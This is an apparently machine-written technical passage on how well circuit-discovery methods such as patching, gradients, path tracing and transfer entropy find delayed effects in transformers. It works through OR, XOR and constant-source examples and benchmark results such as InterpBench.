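Changing both copies together reveals the missing effect. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, define the interaction between two connections as

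effect of changing both − effect of changing the first − effect of changing the second.

Starting from two 1s, the interaction is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. They show that for small changes the interaction is approximately the product of the two changes and the mixed second derivative of the output. In this example the mixed derivative and both changes are −1, so the product is also −1. A second-order method can therefore find an effect that the gradient misses, but it has to consider pairs of connections, which far outnumber the connections themselves.

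Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built this case into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. They tested three ways of finding circuits: ACDC, edge attribution patching, and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the connections. When they damaged states, edge attribution patching found neither head. ACDC and Edge Pruning each found only one, and which one depended on the search order or the starting values of the mask. When they restored states, all three methods found both heads. For a target that needs both inputs to be 1, the methods found both heads when states were damaged but missed at least one when states were restored.

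Chen and colleagues then searched GPT-2 small in both directions on the indirect-object task. The connections found only by restoring states mostly linked heads with the same function to a shared target, which fits the backup heads seen in self-repair. However, this classification requires two circuits of about equal size, because many independent connections are misclassified if one circuit is much larger.

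#### A target that depends on whether two bits differ

Let a and c now be independent, and let the target be 1 when they differ. This is the XOR function:

y = a + c − 2ac.

When the target is the XOR of two bits, a and c, patching either bit always flips it. The derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2c, which is 1 when c is 0 and −1 when c is 1, so the gradient gives the exact effect of each patch. Yet a alone gives no information about the target, and the pairwise transfer entropy from each input is zero.

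In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) use this example to argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow. Conditioning on the other input raises the transfer entropy from each input to 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, but the target holds only 1. They conclude that the information comes from the two inputs together, so no method should assign it to either one. In another of their examples, the target equals the XOR of the source and the target's own previous value. Transfer entropy then assigns the full bit to the source, although the target's past matters just as much.

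Patching and gradients can also miss this effect when their results are averaged across texts. Raising a from 0 to 1 increases the target in half of the texts and decreases it in the other half, so the average change is zero. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) points out that under a common definition of total effect, based on the target's overall distribution, a has a direct effect here but no total effect. Averaging the absolute value of each text's change avoids the problem.

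The zero also depends on c being 0 and 1 equally often. If c is 1 only 10% of the time, transfer entropy from a to the target rises to 0.53 bits, and the average effect of raising a becomes 0.8.

#### A source that never changes

Suppose the source holds the same random bit v throughout a text and the target copies it at every step, so yₜ = xₜ₋₁ = v. Patching xₜ₋₁ to the opposite bit flips yₜ, and the gradient of yₜ with respect to xₜ₋₁ is 1. Transfer entropy is one bit at the first copy, when the target has no past, and zero at every later step, because the target's previous value already equals v. The average over 100 steps is 0.01 bits per step.

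A model that keeps a topic or a secret code available over a long passage could produce this pattern. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) gives a related example in which each of two series copies the other's previous value. Transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even though each series determines the other's next value.

The problem also appears in larger deterministic systems. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next value is a fixed function of its own value and those of its two neighbours. Much of the row settles into a repeating background pattern. A background cell's past almost completely predicts its future, so transfer entropy from its neighbours is nearly zero, but changing a neighbour would still change the cell. Over the whole automaton, transfer entropy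 from a cell to its right-hand neighbour averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when they conditioned on the other neighbour. A measure of the effect of interventions gave 0.523 bits. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend finding the causes with interventions, and only then using transfer entropy to describe how those causes contribute to predictions.

#### Results of the four cases

The last column conditions on the shared token in the first case and on the other input in the OR and XOR cases.

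| Case | Patching | Gradient | Path tracing | Transfer entropy | Conditional transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one token | No change | 0 | No route | 1 bit | 0 |
| OR, both inputs 1 | No change | 0 | Two routes, each scoring 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| OR, both inputs 0 | Target flips | 1 | Two routes, each scoring 1 | 1 bit | 0 |
| XOR | Target flips | 1 or −1 | Two routes, each scoring 1 or −1 | 0 | 1 bit |
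| Constant source | Target flips | 1 | One route, scoring 1 | 0 | No other input |

The gradient agrees with patching in every row because each formula is linear in each input. Real networks can match these formulas at 0 and 1 but curve in between. For example, patching a saturated attention head could flip the target even though the gradient is near zero.

Path tracing finds the right connections in all four cases, but dropping connections with a score of zero would delete both routes in the first OR row. Path tracing can also find a route that has no overall effect. Suppose a relay copies a, and the target is the XOR of a and the relay. Patching a flips the relay, and patching the relay flips the target. But patching a flips both inputs to the XOR, so the target doesn't change. Mueller warns that dependence in neural networks is often not transitive, so two strong connections in a row don't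 establish that the first state affects the last.

Requiring every component to affect the final output can also exclude useful steps. Mueller describes a circuit in Pythia 70M for continuing numbered lists. It included a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but nothing that explained how the model computed it. When Mueller used that feature, rather than the output, as the target of the search, the search found earlier features for individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Researchers studying delayed effects can likewise measure the effect on both a later state and the predicted token.

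### Transfer entropy on evolved logic circuits

In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) tested transfer entropy on larger circuits with known wiring. They used simulated evolution to produce artificial brains, each with 16 on-off neurons connected by two-input logic gates. Of these brains, 98 detected motion perfectly and 71 located sounds perfectly.

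The researchers had much better conditions than they would have had with a real brain. They recorded every neuron without noise, presented every possible input, and knew that all influences took exactly one time step. They treated any positive transfer entropy as a link.

| | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true links found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Share of unconnected pairs reported as linked | 6.4% | 15.0% |
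| True links found per brain | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links per brain | 15.2 | 34.4 |

Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so more than half of the reported links were false even though the false-alarm rates look low. Some of the false links ran backwards, from a neuron to one that influenced it. A higher threshold would remove some false links but also some true ones.

A transformer has many more pairs to test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reachability rule allows 507,904 ordered pairs of heads. If none were connected, a false-alarm rate of 6.4% would produce about 32,500 false links. The microprocessor test also had complete recordings and still produced wrong connections, so better recording alone doesn't solve the problem.

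### Transformers with known circuits

Patching, gradient and path methods have been tested on actual transformers. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly which components carry out each step. But most of the weights in a compiled model are zero, unlike those in a trained model.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits with more realistic weights. All but one of the circuits came from compiled programs. During training, the researchers swapped matching states between runs in both the compiled model and the new one, and rewarded the new model for responding in the same way. They also swapped states outside the intended circuit and penalized any change in the output. Without this second step, components outside the circuit often affected the answer.

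Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients were statistically indistinguishable, while ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly. The models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they matched the circuit perfectly. The integrated-gradients version seems to have avoided this problem by averaging gradients along a path.

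The known circuits may not be completely right. Setting some components outside them to zero (zero ablation) changed the output, but replacing the same components with averages did not. Gupta and colleagues note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable, so the fault could be in the ablation or in the circuits.

Tan and colleagues reran the methods on a different set of 16 known circuits, 15 of them from InterpBench. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a method ranks a random true connection above a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They also measured precision (the share of selected connections that are true) and recall (the share of true connections selected), limiting each method to at most as many connections as the true circuit contains. The table gives the median for each measure.

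| Method | How it scores connections | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Patching | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Averaged gradients | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Edge attribution patching | One gradient | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learned mask | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Even the best methods, with an AUROC close to 1, missed about 40% of the true connections when they selected a circuit of the right size. The median circuit contains only 5.7% of a model's connections, so a method can rank most false connections low and still place a few above the true ones. A circuit selected this way will probably leave out part of the route that produces a delayed effect.

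Ordinary edge attribution patching did better here than in the earlier test. This may be because Tan and colleagues tested a different set of models and used separate models to decide whether to rank each method's scores by sign or by absolute size. Edge attribution patching had a mean AUROC of 0.896, lower than its median, so it still did badly on some circuits. ACDC's mean was 0.956. The order of the top methods also isn't settled. When Tan and colleagues calculated the AUROC from only ten fixed circuit sizes, integrated gradients had the highest median and ACDC fell behind several methods.

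Reproducing a model's behaviour is weak evidence for a route. Circuits found by subnetwork probing preserved behaviour almost as well as ACDC's, with average scores of 0.952 against 0.956, but the method was much worse at identifying the true connections.

Real language models have no established ground truth, so researchers usually have to rely on behaviour. MIB, a circuit-finding benchmark from 2025, mainly scores circuits this way. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients has the best average score on MIB. Their own results suggest that a model can have several equally good circuits for one task, so a circuit that overlaps little with a single reference circuit isn't always wrong.

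Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested two known mechanisms by training small transformers on prompts in which a cue determined whether the model should copy a token from earlier in the text or ignore the text and answer from memory. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and ACDC found circuits that differed in structure and behaviour. This is useful evidence that the method can separate a delayed copy from an answer that doesn't need the earlier text. But the circuits did not distinguish between token positions, so the test can't show whether the method found the right source position.

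### Tests that vary the lag

None of these benchmarks scores methods separately at each lag, and no transformer benchmark seems to include Granger causality or transfer entropy. InterpBench circuits specify which components are connected, but not which token positions. A connection between two heads counts once, whether it carries information over one token or fifty, so a method could get a perfect score without finding the lag. Haklay and colleagues score connections at separate positions, but they tested their method on real language models, whose true circuits are unknown.

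A good starting point for such a benchmark is a task from D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*. In each sequence, the next token depends only on the token k positions before it. The value of k changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to work it out from the text. D'Angelo and colleagues wrote down the weights of a three-layer transformer that does this:

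1. The first layer calculates how likely each token is under every possible value of k.
2. The second layer averages these results over the text.
3. The third layer uses the averages to choose a value of k and copies the token at that distance.

The constructed model performed as well as trained ones and had similar attention patterns. Transformers with only two attention layers could not solve the task.

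Because the weights are known, the correct lag profile is largely known too. The model predicts token T+1 at position T, so the copied token is k−1 positions back. Changing it should produce a large spike at that lag. Every other token has a small effect because it provides some of the evidence about k, only about a thousandth of it in a text of 1,000 tokens. Freezing attention should leave the spike and remove the effect of the evidence.

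Lagged estimators would face a harder test, because the text itself contains a dependence at lag k. A good estimator applied to the tokens alone should find that lag even if the model has learned nothing. An estimator would count as measuring the model only if it gave different results for a trained and an untrained transformer reading the same sequences. Researchers could also build the OR, XOR and constant-source cases into the task at lags of 1, 10 and 100 to see whether each method's errors grow with the lag.
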